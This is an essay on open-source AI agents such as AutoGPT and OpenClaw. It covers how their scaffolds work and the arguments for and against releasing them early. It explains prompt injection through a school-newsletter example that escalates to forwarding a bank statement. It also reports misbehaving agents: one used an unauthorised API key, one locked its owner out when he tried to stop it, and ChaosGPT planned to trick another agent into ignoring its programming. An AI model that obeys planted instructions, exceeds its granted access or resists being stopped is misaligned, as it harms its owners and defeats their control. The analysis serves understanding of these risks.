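# Building AI agents in the open: the benefits and risks of public prototyping

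## What open-source AI agents are and how they spread, 2023–2026

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Since the spring of 2023, hobbyists and small teams have published experimental code for such agents so that anyone could run it, change it and report what went wrong. Two unfinished agents released this way, a practice called public prototyping, have reached the top of GitHub, the website where programmers share code. People who worry about the risks of AI disagree about the practice. Some want failures to come early, while agents are weak, while others think nobody should release a system to the public before its makers can control it.

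Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, requires a state that persists between conversations, plans of several steps, the use of outside tools, and enough autonomy to act without a person approving each step. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues), which describes a two-week attempt in February 2026 to break a handful of live agents, requires only that the system plan and act towards a goal over multiple rounds. A chatbot that just answers questions meets neither definition, and neither does a script that forwards mail by a fixed rule.

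### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only takes in and returns text, so it cannot open an inbox. To do that, it needs a scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. The scaffold is the code around the model that provides the loop, memory, tools and permissions. It sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a format for requesting them. If the reply contains a request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The round ends when a reply contains no request.

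OpenClaw, the largest of the open agent projects, suggests that new users start by having the agent watch an inbox for emails from their children's school and send a message on Telegram, a chat app, when something important comes in. Suppose a parent sets this up. The parent sends the goal as a chat message, and the scaffold passes it to the model along with any notes on file about the family. The model returns a short plan and a first request, to search for unread mail from the school. The search finds a lunch menu and a notice that a museum trip needs a signed form by Thursday. The scaffold includes both emails in the next call, and the model returns a request to send a Telegram message about the form. The scaffold sends the message, then records in a file that the parent has been told about the trip. Half an hour later the loop starts again, with that record included in the model's input.

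The memory in this example is just a text file. As theagentstack points out in *OpenClaw Architecture*, the model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change between rounds, and all continuity comes from reading and writing files.

Agents can easily lose track of which messages they have answered. Shapira and colleagues told one of their agents to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when to stop. They asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail. The process took several days, though a human assistant would have understood the original instruction at once.

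### Four things that can be open

People use "open" loosely to describe agents. The word can refer to the scaffold's code, the model's weights, the test results, or the running system, and an agent can be open in one of these respects without being open in the others.

OpenClaw's code is open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell it, but the model an agent runs on may not be open. Shapira and colleagues ran some of their OpenClaw agents on Claude Opus, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, and others on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Even a company with a wholly closed product could publish its test results and its threat model, a catalogue of the ways to attack the product. Shapira and colleagues put the raw logs of their experiments online with their findings, and OpenClaw develops its threat model in public on the grounds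 that attackers already know the techniques and most users do not.

The deployer, the person or firm that runs a copy and connects it to accounts, decides who can access the running system. A deployer can take public code, run it on a private machine behind a password and keep everyone else out. Shapira and colleagues did roughly this before inviting twenty researchers in. A copy that people can reach from the public internet is called an exposed instance, whether or not its deployer meant to expose it.

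Most agents described as open source combine a public scaffold with a closed model accessed through a paid interface. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, noted that the first wave of agent software was free but that OpenAI charged for every call to its model. OpenClaw originally ran on Claude. It now works with almost any model, though the version 2.0 installer first checks the user's computer for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, paid access keys and local models. A company that serves the model can refuse service to a user or change the model's behaviour for everyone at once, but nobody has that control over an open-weight model running on a private machine. Running an agent this way is no longer unusual. The chip maker Nvidia, for example, offers a package that installs OpenClaw and Nvidia's own open models with a single command.

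### The first wave: AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small company, uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023. The program used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to turn a goal into a list of tasks, rank them by priority, carry them out using plug-ins and add new tasks as it went. It used an external database as memory.

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, created BabyAGI. He told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and new to GitHub. He had seen people use ChatGPT as a pretend co-founder for their start-ups and wondered whether he could automate the founder entirely. A friend named the project. The original version only wrote out tasks and responses to them, and other programmers added the tools that let it act on the world.

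By mid-April AutoGPT was number one on GitHub. That month Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, wrote in *On AutoGPT* that it had accomplished nothing at all, though he then allowed that some users found it handy for market research. He wrote that it otherwise lost focus, got caught in loops and left work half done, and that the successes people reported were mostly things GPT-4 could do without the wrapper. Kahn's account is more favorable. He mentions videos of people using BabyAGI to prospect for sales, and reports that others had used AutoGPT to research products and prepare for podcasts, and that several had used versions of these programs to develop, test and debug software. But he does not say how good any of the work was, and Mowshowitz was struck by how few people were showing off results. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, thought the most immediate danger was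 that a looping agent would run up a large bill with OpenAI.

### OpenClaw

Over the next two years programmers built more orderly scaffolds, such as AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph, for other programmers to use. The next agent to catch on with the public began as a weekend project. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had founded a software company, wanted to send his computer a request from his phone while he was out and have it do the job. He assumed the big AI labs had already built this, but he found nothing he liked, so he wrote a prototype that worked through WhatsApp.

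An episode in Marrakesh persuaded Steinberger that his agent was more than a remote control. According to *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), he sent the agent a voice message, which he had never set it up to handle. The file had no extension to show its type, but the agent worked out that it was audio and looked for transcription software on the computer. When it found none, it used a key it came across for OpenAI's paid services to have the recording transcribed, then carried on with the request. AutoGPT would very probably have got stuck repeating the same steps. Nobody had told the agent to use that key, though 凤凰网 presents the episode purely as a success.

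Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, traced the project's names through its Git history, the log of every change to the code. The project began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp, and was called Clawdbot by early January. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic raised concerns about its trademark, and OpenClaw three days later. Its popularity began to grow rapidly that same week. By 15 February it had about 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. React, a toolkit for building web pages, had taken ten years to reach 243,000 stars. By Li and colleagues' count, OpenClaw overtook it on 3 March and became the most-starred software project on the site.

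Much of the growth that followed came from China, where people called it a "lobster craze" after the project's mascot. At least fourteen leading Chinese internet, model and hardware companies had launched related products, according to an April tally cited by 凤凰网. Imitations and offshoots also multiplied elsewhere, and "claw" became a common noun for an agent that runs on personal hardware, communicates through chat apps and works on a schedule. Some offshoots were a reaction to the size of the original. NanoClaw, for instance, has a core of about 4,000 lines, short enough for one person to read. There was also a social network for the agents, called Moltbook.

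The number of people using OpenClaw is much less clear than the number of stars it has. The project reports 4.5 million new "claws" a week but doesn't define the term. 凤凰网 doubts that OpenClaw will keep its users. It reports that once the novelty wore off, many ordinary users could not think of a job that justified leaving a computer on all day, and that upgrades kept breaking their existing setups.

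In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would move the project into a foundation. By the summer OpenClaw was an American non-profit with its first full-time staff and a stated purpose of keeping the code open and independent. Its independence rests partly on trust, because Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working for OpenAI, a major donor that has promised to leave the project open.

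Version 2.0 followed at the end of August 2026, with work from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. It drew on more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), about half of all those the project had ever merged. The maintainers had previously put out 106 releases in 230 days, most within a day or two of the last. They then paused releases for nearly seven weeks to prepare this one, because the volume of contributions had outgrown both the code and their release process. They had set out to simplify installation but ended up changing nearly everything, including security settings. At that point the project had over 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, or separate copies for people to develop on their own. OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), was more ordinary. Its additions included full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

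### The parts of OpenClaw

The central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the deployer's machine and connects the model to chat apps, tools, memory and a scheduler. All Things Open's *OpenClaw* attributes much of the design's popularity with developers to its interface. People talk to the agent in WhatsApp, Signal, Slack or iMessage, as they would to a colleague, so they don't have to learn a new application.

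The agent's character and memory are stored in a folder of plain text files. According to the official OpenClaw documentation page *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and its boundaries, and USER.md the owner's preferences. MEMORY.md stores long-term facts, and a separate log covers each day. The scaffold adds the main files to the model's input at the start of a session. Because the length of that input is limited, the scaffold also compresses long conversations from time to time. Just before doing so, it prompts the agent to save anything important to the memory files.

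The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions, as Shapira and colleagues stress. The files only provide guidance as part of the model's input. The model will usually follow a rule in AGENTS.md against deleting email, but only the scaffold's permissions or a sandbox can remove the agent's ability to delete email. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach. The folder is not a sandbox, and on a personal computer with default settings, an OpenClaw agent has access to every file, password and service on the machine.

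OpenClaw can also act when nobody has written to it. By default, the gateway prompts the agent every thirty minutes to go through a checklist and deal with whatever needs attention. This prompt is called a heartbeat, or a "proactive check" in recent versions, and the deployer can reschedule or delete it. If nothing needs attention, the owner gets no message. Scheduled jobs (cron jobs) run at set times instead, for example to send a summary of the day's appointments at seven each morning.

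It is debatable how independent this makes the agents. Li and colleagues place OpenClaw as high as the fourth of five levels on one scale of autonomy, because its design allows an agent to break down a complex goal and pursue it from start to finish. Shapira and colleagues put their own agents at level two on a different scale, which runs from zero to five. Their agents could send email and run commands unaided but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. They also made little use of heartbeats and scheduled jobs, and kept asking for instructions even after being told to work alone. I don't think the different scales explain the whole gap, because Li and colleagues are grading what the software permits, while Shapira and colleagues are grading what it did in February 2026 with the models of the time.

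A skill is an add-on, written in plain text or code, that tells the agent how to do a new kind of task. Deployers can write a skill themselves, have the agent write one, or download one from ClawHub, the project's public directory, where most of the authors are strangers. When ClawHub opened, the project did not require anyone to review a skill before publication, so deployers who installed one were giving a stranger's possibly unreviewed instructions to a program with access to their email and files.

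### Prompt injection

Instructions from strangers can also reach an agent without anyone installing them. Prompt injection is text from an outsider, for example in an email or a web page, that an agent treats as an instruction. Suppose a member of the parents' committee adds a line to the school newsletter asking any AI assistant that summarises it to include a joke about penguins. The agent follows the line, and the parent gets the joke that evening along with a reminder about the museum trip. This can happen because the scaffold pastes the newsletter into the model's input, in the same stream of text as the parent's request and the contents of SOUL.md. Labels can mark the newsletter as outside material, but they are also text, and no mechanism forces the model to respect them.

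Nobody broke into a system in this case, and restricting who could message the agent would have made no difference. OpenClaw's maintainers warn deployers that even if only the owner can message the agent, any search result, attachment or pasted log it processes can carry hostile instructions. Smaller and older models are easier to manipulate this way, so the maintainers treat the choice of model as a first layer of defence. To protect anything a deployer could not afford to lose, they recommend hard limits such as sandboxes and approval of individual commands.

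The penguin line in the newsletter becomes a serious matter when the agent has private data, takes in content from outsiders, and can send messages or otherwise act on the world. Li and colleagues discuss this combination under its common name, the "lethal trifecta". Suppose the newsletter's last line instead asked the agent to forward the parent's latest bank statement to a certain address. An agent without access to the statement could not forward it. An agent that processed only the parent's own notes would never see the request. An agent that could write only to the parent would send them a puzzling message, and the statement would go no further. When all three conditions hold, the outsider can use every permission the owner has granted the agent.

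A personal assistant is useful largely because it meets all three. OpenClaw's design adds another difficulty because the agent can edit its own memory and instruction files. If a planted line gets into one of them, it can reappear in later sessions, long after the parent has deleted the email, and the next heartbeat can trigger it when nobody is using the agent.

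## The case for building agents in public early

People who favour releasing agents early acknowledge that the agents are easy to hijack. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted on his blog, thezvi, in April 2023 that anyone who let an AutoGPT-style agent read their email would probably regret it, because of prompt injection. In the same post, he wrote that he had become more confident that the arrival of such agents was good. He expected people to build agents regardless of what others wanted, and he wanted them to do it while the underlying models were still weak.

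### The agent overhang

Mowshowitz's first choice, which he called Plan A, was for AI systems not to be agents at all. Under this plan, a successor to GPT-4 would be far better than any human at answering questions but would have no goals. People could ask it how to build a safe fusion plant or make themselves smarter, and take their time deciding whether and how to build agents. Mowshowitz was unsure whether such a model was possible, since training might at some point produce agent-like behaviour without any scaffold. Plan A also required that nobody add a scaffold on purpose, but AutoGPT, a scaffold that turned GPT-4 into an agent, had just reached the top of GitHub.

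That left Plan B, which rests on four premises:

1. People who can get hold of a capable model will try to turn it into an agent as fast as they can, and nobody can stop them.
2. If they succeed only once models are very capable, the world will face very capable agents all at once.
3. If they start with weak models, agents will become more capable gradually.
4. Gradual improvement brings small failures first, and these give people warnings and a chance to correct their mistakes.

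Mowshowitz concluded that it was better to turn existing models into agents straight away. He wanted to avoid an agent overhang, a gap between what existing models could do as agents and what people have built with them so far. He applied the argument to threats to human survival and to smaller risks such as malware.

The claim that people will build agents regardless has held up well, but it still matters how soon they build them and how good the agents are. A hobbyist who publishes a crude agent that a dozen others were about to write changes very little, but if the agent is much better and comes a year before anyone else would have published one, everybody has to deal with it sooner. OpenClaw is somewhere in between. Steinberger built it from existing parts, and one admirer quoted on OpenClaw's site describes it as the kind of leap that only required someone to glue the parts together.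 Somebody else would presumably have done so before long, though it is impossible to say when.

OpenClaw is also some evidence against the idea that starting early makes progress gradual. A large gap had opened up even though hobbyists had been building agents in public for two and a half years. Mowshowitz's *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026) quotes a half-joking complaint that holding things back from the public creates overhangs and that all this should have happened in 2024. The most likely explanation is that a good scaffold doesn't help until the model is good enough to support it, so AutoGPT's users could not have closed a gap that opened only with later models.

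In one experiment that Mowshowitz proposed, an agent would control a character in an online game and try to gather as much gold as possible. Players could buy extra accounts with the game's own currency, so the agent could earn more by running more copies of itself, and researchers would see whether it shut out everyone else. He admitted that an agent able to take over the game by persuading human players might not stop there, so the experiment would become unsafe at about the point where its results became informative. He also asked people to say in advance which results would frighten them, since warnings are useful only if people act on them. But he did not expect such commitments to hold. If testers found something that everyone had previously called a reason not to release a model, he thought the company would most likely promise safeguards, change its criteria and release the model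 anyway.

Small failures might even make people less careful. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) expected OpenClaw's users to take bigger and bigger risks until something terrible happened. He cited the normalisation of deviance, in which people who break a safety rule without consequences come to see doing so as normal. For example, an owner whose agent has leaked nothing for six months may well give it their bank password.

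Mowshowitz made much the same case again in 2026 about OpenClaw and Moltbook, the social network for its agents. It turned out that anyone could access Moltbook's database, which included keys that would have let a stranger post as any agent on the site. *Welcome to Moltbook* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thought this looked bad but was grateful to see AI's security problems exposed while the stakes were relatively low. Mowshowitz agreed, and expected nearly all the damage to fall on people who had chosen to run the agents.

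Mowshowitz discusses an agent whose owner had told it to save the environment. By the owner's account, it spammed other agents with long messages about saving water by writing less, then locked him out of his accounts when he tried to stop it. After about four hours, a friend unplugged the computer. Mowshowitz guessed that someone had set this up as a joke that got out of hand. He still valued the incident because he expects something similar to happen by accident one day, with an agent that copies itself elsewhere before anyone can unplug it. His reasoning seems fair. A staged incident can alert people to a possibility, but it is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way or why, and Mowshowitz warns that the more viral a Moltbook story is, the more likely it is to be fake.

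### Christiano's argument and its arithmetic

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, made a narrower case in July 2023. A team at the centre was testing whether agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could do dangerous things, and people worried about AI disagreed over how much the team should publish. A detailed account of what agents can do might attract investment, or give someone an idea for a better agent. Christiano wanted the team to share considerably more, including its tasks, its results and its impressions of where agents did well or badly. He also favoured publishing details of an agent's design when they were hard to separate from the results.

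He tentatively guessed that better agents would be good for safety on balance, but he was hesitant about deliberately speeding them up for that purpose. He strongly discouraged anyone from taking it up as a project, since companies would be looking for the same improvements anyway. So he was mainly defending the publication of test results, and a company with a closed product can publish those too. His argument only partly supports releasing the code of a new and better agent.

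Christiano had two reasons to think better agents might help. First, agents work through steps written in ordinary language, which people can check, although critics doubted from the start that this would last. Second, low spending on agents could create an overhang. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, a little extra money could produce a large jump in what AI could do, and companies would spend that money quickly once the incentives grew. Making the easy improvements now leaves fewer for that later rush, so progress is faster now and slower afterwards.

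He put rough numbers on this trade, and they fit a one-line formula. Suppose that work on agents brings AI forward by one day now and gives back *c* days later. Let *v* be the value of a later day, measured in today's days. The net effect is then

*cv* − 1

Christiano guessed that *c* was about 0.5. He put *v* at about 2 for technical research, because by then far more people will be working on the risks, with more relevant systems to study. On these estimates, the half day that comes back is worth one of today's days, which cancels the loss (0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0).

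He was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9, and the answer changes a good deal over that range. He also thought *v* might be much higher than 2 in many cases. A day of policy work in 2023 seemed to him worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. The table therefore includes a column for *v* = 4.

| Days given back later (*c*) | Net effect if *v* = 2 | Net effect if *v* = 4 | Break-even *v* |
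|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | none |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | +0.5 | +2 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 | 1.11 |

Setting the net effect to zero gives *v* = 1/*c*, the value in the last column. If a quarter of a day is recovered, a later day has to be worth four of today's to break even. If nothing is recovered, no value of *v* is high enough.

*c* could also be negative. Impressive agents attract money and talent to AI in general, and techniques developed now may also make later agents stronger. If each day gained now brought a further half-day of acceleration later, *c* would be −0.5 and, with *v* at 2, the trade would lose two days. Christiano had heard this momentum argument and thought the previous ten years of AI pointed fairly strongly the other way, but he didn't consider the question straightforward.

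Christiano's own reasoning also makes the case weaker today than it was in 2023. He argued that *c* must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding everything up by a day just makes everything happen a day sooner. It should be above that average for neglected kinds of work and below it for well-funded ones. Agents were arguably neglected when AutoGPT came out. By mid-2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI were all contributing engineers or products to OpenClaw alone, according to the announcement of its foundation. If agents are already well funded, an extra improvement now does less to reduce a later rush, and *c* is probably lower than his estimate of 0.5.

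The formula leaves out the chance that a jump in ability does irreversible damage. It treats faster progress as a loss of time to prepare, which is reasonable if people get to use the time that is regained. Anyone who thinks that speeding up agents makes an irreversible disaster more likely has to subtract that risk separately. At Christiano's central guesses the net effect is zero, so even a small added risk would make it negative.

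He was much more confident about sharing information. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from any extra speed, and thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. Companies that underestimate their own systems are less likely to take adequate precautions, and governments respond largely to what they know AI can do, at least until a major disaster happens. The people pushing AI forward already have a good feel for their models, so published results mostly inform everyone else.

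The five-to-ten ratio is not based on measurement. Publication can also make a test well known, and companies may then compete to score highest on a measure of dangerous abilities. The centre's team partly avoided this in its first report by giving only the number of agents that completed each task, which made it harder to compare different companies' models.

### Letting the public see agents

Christiano was writing about evidence that researchers collect and publish. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who had earlier studied cognitive biases, thinks ordinary people will respond more strongly to agents they can watch, and in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) he predicted that watching agents think would shift public opinion. He based this partly on his own experience of reading the plans of ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT told to destroy humanity, which had given him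 his first visceral fear of AI. In the same list of predictions, he called the ease of building agents terrible news for anyone hoping that AI's abilities would grow slowly.

Herd saw an early example in Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose aggressive behaviour after its 2023 launch drew press attention. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs* (2023), he pointed to Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, who still doubted that they were really intelligent but had become more worried about how hastily companies were deploying them. Herd called this a curious upside of reckless deployment.

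By late 2024 Herd had a fuller explanation of why agents should matter more than chatbots. A chatbot does nothing between conversations, so people can be impressed by its intelligence without wondering what it is doing. Something that has goals and keeps working while its owner sleeps might seem much more like a creature. In *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, he compared the possible change in attitudes to early 2020, when a few people became very worried about COVID and told everyone they knew, and attitudes changed within weeks. Ideally, he thought, agents would get stuck at a stage where they were too slow and error-prone to take over anything but still did major damage, preferably just by wasting millions of dollars of their users' money. Even so, he called this a weak argument for advancing agents.

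His later piece, *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter*, describes how this might happen. In this scenario, businesses give agents tasks slightly beyond what they can reliably do, because an agent that does half a job may still be worth having. As the agents improve, businesses give them harder tasks, so the public keeps seeing mistakes. Herd expects some of these mistakes to look like bad intentions, for example when an agent offers a customer a kickback.

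Alarm of this kind may come too late or change nothing. One reader of Herd's piece argued that the strongest models would by then be hidden inside companies or under government control, so people would judge AI by its error-prone public versions while much more capable ones ran in private. Herd agreed that this was the crux. Another reader pointed out that in "AI 2027", a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, the public strongly dislikes the leading AI company by August 2027. Herd replied that advanced AI arrives more slowly in his own scenario, which gives people more time to see agents at work.

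A clumsy agent also may not frighten people. One reader of Herd's 2023 post said AutoGPT had made them less worried, because ChaosGPT had made no progress toward its goal. Herd himself lists as an open question why incompetence should cause alarm and not just laughter. He also fears that opinion could split along party lines, as it did in America over climate change, where half of the public became more sceptical as the scientific evidence grew. If public anger slowed AI only in the United States, he thinks it could tighten a race with China and lead companies to cut corners on safety.

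### Code that anyone can inspect

OpenClaw's maintainers make a more practical argument. In a spring 2026 post on OpenClaw's site about the project's security, Steinberger conceded that nothing that can run tools, hold passwords and install plugins is safe by default. But he argued that the project had become safer quickly because it was open, and that openness was how it would get to be safe at all.

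Public code is meant to let the companies and researchers who depend on it find and fix flaws without waiting for a vendor. Outsiders had filed more than 1,300 security reports by the end of April, though the maintainers dismissed over half as invalid. Nvidia contributed engineering time, while Tencent supplied full-time maintainers and a direct line to its own security team. When either company fixes a flaw, everyone else running the code can install the fix. Some fixes removed features that ordinary users liked, mainly to protect companies that share an agent among many people.

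IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents* quotes Chris Hay, an engineer at the company, who thought these messy early experiments could help the industry build the guardrails it needs. Hay doubted that workplaces would adopt OpenClaw soon because it had too many vulnerabilities. Within months, Microsoft announced Scout, a workplace assistant built on OpenClaw's technology with added security controls. This gives some support to his point about experiments, though it also shows that they may reach workplaces quickly.

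Inspection has a limit when the scaffold is public and the model is not. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code to find out whether an agent may delete email without approval, but to find out whether an agent running on Claude or GPT will delete it, they have to run the agent and watch, which they can also do with a closed product.

Somebody also has to review contributions, and much of OpenClaw's code now comes from other AI systems. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), some contributors ran automated "software factories" that searched the project for problems and submitted hundreds of changes each. Maintainers increasingly use AI tools to review these submissions. They treated a contributor's record of accepted changes as a sign of trustworthiness until people began copying others' work to build up their own records.

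Reports of security flaws have the same problem. In his April 2026 talk *State of the Claw*, Steinberger said that AI tools produce reports faster than maintainers can assess them, and that the reports rarely come with a useful fix. He wants researchers to get more credit for repairing a flaw than for announcing one. Advocates of open code have traditionally assumed that outside attention is scarce and mostly helpful. OpenClaw gets plenty of attention, and its maintainers spend much of their time working out what they can trust.

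### Control by the user

A separate argument for open agents is that people should own the software that reads their mail. The foundation's slogan is "Your agent, your machine, your rules." A personal agent may hold more information about its owner than any earlier program did, and with a hosted service, a company holds all of it. In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger contrasts this with an agent that keeps its owner's data at home and sends limited information to a stronger model only when it has to. He adds that such an agent can use any service its owner can already use, including ones that start-ups struggle to get formal permission to connect to. If a company raises its prices or withdraws a model, the owner can switch to another model and keep the agent's memory.

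Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist quoted by IBM, sees OpenClaw as a sign that a community could build a useful agent out of separate parts. Many in the industry had assumed that a reliable agent needed one company to control the model, memory, tools and security together. She still thinks that tight control makes sense in some fields for security reasons.

How much control the owner has depends on the model. The company running a hosted model receives every email that the scaffold includes in the model's input. Only a local model keeps all the data on the owner's hardware, but the models that fit on a personal computer tend to be smaller and easier to manipulate. Owners also depend on the project staying neutral, and Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger's move to OpenAI was controversial because OpenClaw had come to represent a challenge to the established AI companies. The foundation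 says on its site that donors do not direct the project, that the code favours no lab's model, and that there is no paid version to steer people towards.

Control is also of limited use to people who don't know how to exercise it. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* called the software unsafe for anyone without serious technical expertise. The maintainers have tried tighter default restrictions, but users complained, and looser ones make security incidents more likely. When Steinberger announced his new job on his blog, steipete, he said he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use. He said this would take much more thought about safety, as well as access to the latest models and research.

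The argument from user control also conflicts with the hope that early failures will be survivable. In 2023 a reader of Herd's post on agentized models suggested that the first serious disaster caused by an agent like AutoGPT would probably be limited, since OpenAI could end it by refusing to answer the agent's calls. The same reader worried that by the time an agent running on an open model did something alarming, it might be impossible to stop. OpenClaw owners can now choose such a model, which protects them from the company but also removes the easiest way to stop an agent that goes wrong.

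## The case against releasing agents before they can be controlled

Critics of early release argue that nobody can promise the first failures will be small enough to learn from, as supporters expect, because anyone with a GitHub account can decide for everyone else that an agent is ready. They make four arguments that don't depend on one another.

### One person is enough

Suppose eleven programmers have each worked out how to let an agent copy itself onto new machines. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but none of them can be sure of that. Each thinks it over honestly and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9 to the eleventh power, or 31 per cent, which leaves a 69 per cent chance that at least one does. If they had agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of publication would have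 been about 0.03 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. If each of *n* people misjudges with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

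1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In their model, *p* depends on how bad the idea is. Each person's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of those errors, about 16 per cent of people will think the idea is good, and in a group of four the chance that someone acts on it is about 50 per cent. If the true value is three standard deviations below zero, only about one person in 740 will think the idea is good, so a group of four would almost never go ahead with it. In a group of a thousand, the chance that someone does is 74 per cent. Keeping an agent's design within a small team therefore protects against terrible ideas, and publishing it on GitHub removes most of that protection.

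Nobody in the model is selfish. Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide some hunting. Many other landowners could have imported rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Programmers read the same blogs and pick up one another's opinions, so it is too simple to assume that their errors are independent. When people think alike, one of them is less likely to make a mistake that the others don't, so the curse is weaker than the formula suggests. A vote also protects them less, because they may all make the same mistake.

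Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone in this position to treat other people's restraint as evidence. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate that the benefits outweigh the harms, but if four people could act, each should wait until their estimate of the net benefit is a standard deviation above zero. This advice would have given Steinberger a reason to pause when he found that the big labs had not built the agent he wanted. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, had noted earlier that year that technology companies were holding back from agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. But inaction is ambiguous evidence, because some people hold back after weighing the risks and others just haven't had the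 idea or the time.

ChaosGPT is the best-known early case of someone using an agent recklessly. Soon after AutoGPT came out in 2023, a user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and ran it in continuous mode, in which it carries on without asking for approval. AutoGPT's instructions called this mode potentially dangerous and recommended against it.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes a video of the agent, ChaosGPT, at work. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers who liked such weapons. It then started a second agent to help with the research, but the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to trick the second agent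 into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to searching alone. By the time Vice published its story, ChaosGPT had produced only two tweets, from an account with 19 followers.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* called this an example of the unilateralist's curse, on the grounds that once an AI can do severe harm, only one person has to ask for it. This stretches the original idea, which Bostrom and colleagues applied to people who mean well but misjudge, whereas ChaosGPT's user was either joking or malicious. But the arithmetic is the same, so if one user in 100,000 would give an agent such a goal, and 100,000 people have the software, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

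Some readers of Herd's post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* wanted the user prosecuted. One reader objected that the choice of goal didn't matter, because an agent capable of killing everyone would be just as dangerous if asked to make cookies. On that view, screening out malicious users would not help much.

The first of two replies to the argument from recklessness is that keeping a system closed does not prevent misuse. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent ran on one of OpenAI's models through the company's official interface, so it relied on a closed model throughout. Still, because the model was closed, OpenAI could at least have cut off the user's access.

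The second objection is that people who act alone often turn out to be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They suspect that people remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also think that scholars of past centuries deferred too much to authority, so a push towards acting alone may have done some good then. Scientists now win prizes for being first, and that deference has weakened. It is probably weaker still among hobbyists who compete for stars on GitHub.

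Groups can overcome the curse. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they kept to the pause until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. They worked in a fairly small profession, with employers and journals that could hold them to an agreement, whereas the people who publish agents have no comparable ties.

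### Code that nobody can take back

The unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo a mistake. A developer who regrets publishing an agent can delete the original, but not the copies on other people's computers. A later security fix protects only those who install it, and anyone who prefers the unsafe version can keep it.

The safeguards are also easy to remove. Suppose an agent's scaffold requires the owner's approval before the agent deletes email. This check is a few lines of code on the owner's machine, which the owner can delete or ask another AI to delete. ChaosGPT's user did not have to edit any code, because AutoGPT came with an optional continuous mode that let it act without approval.

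Critics mainly worry that a published scaffold can outlast the model its author tested it with. Herd wrote that ChaosGPT was too stupid to get very far but would get smarter with every improvement to the model or the code around it. OpenClaw users can now change the model in the settings. A developer might spend a month checking that an agent on this year's model never does anything worse than waste money, and then somebody connects the same code to next year's model. The developer's tests are little guide to how that combination will behave, and by then the developer has no way to stop it.

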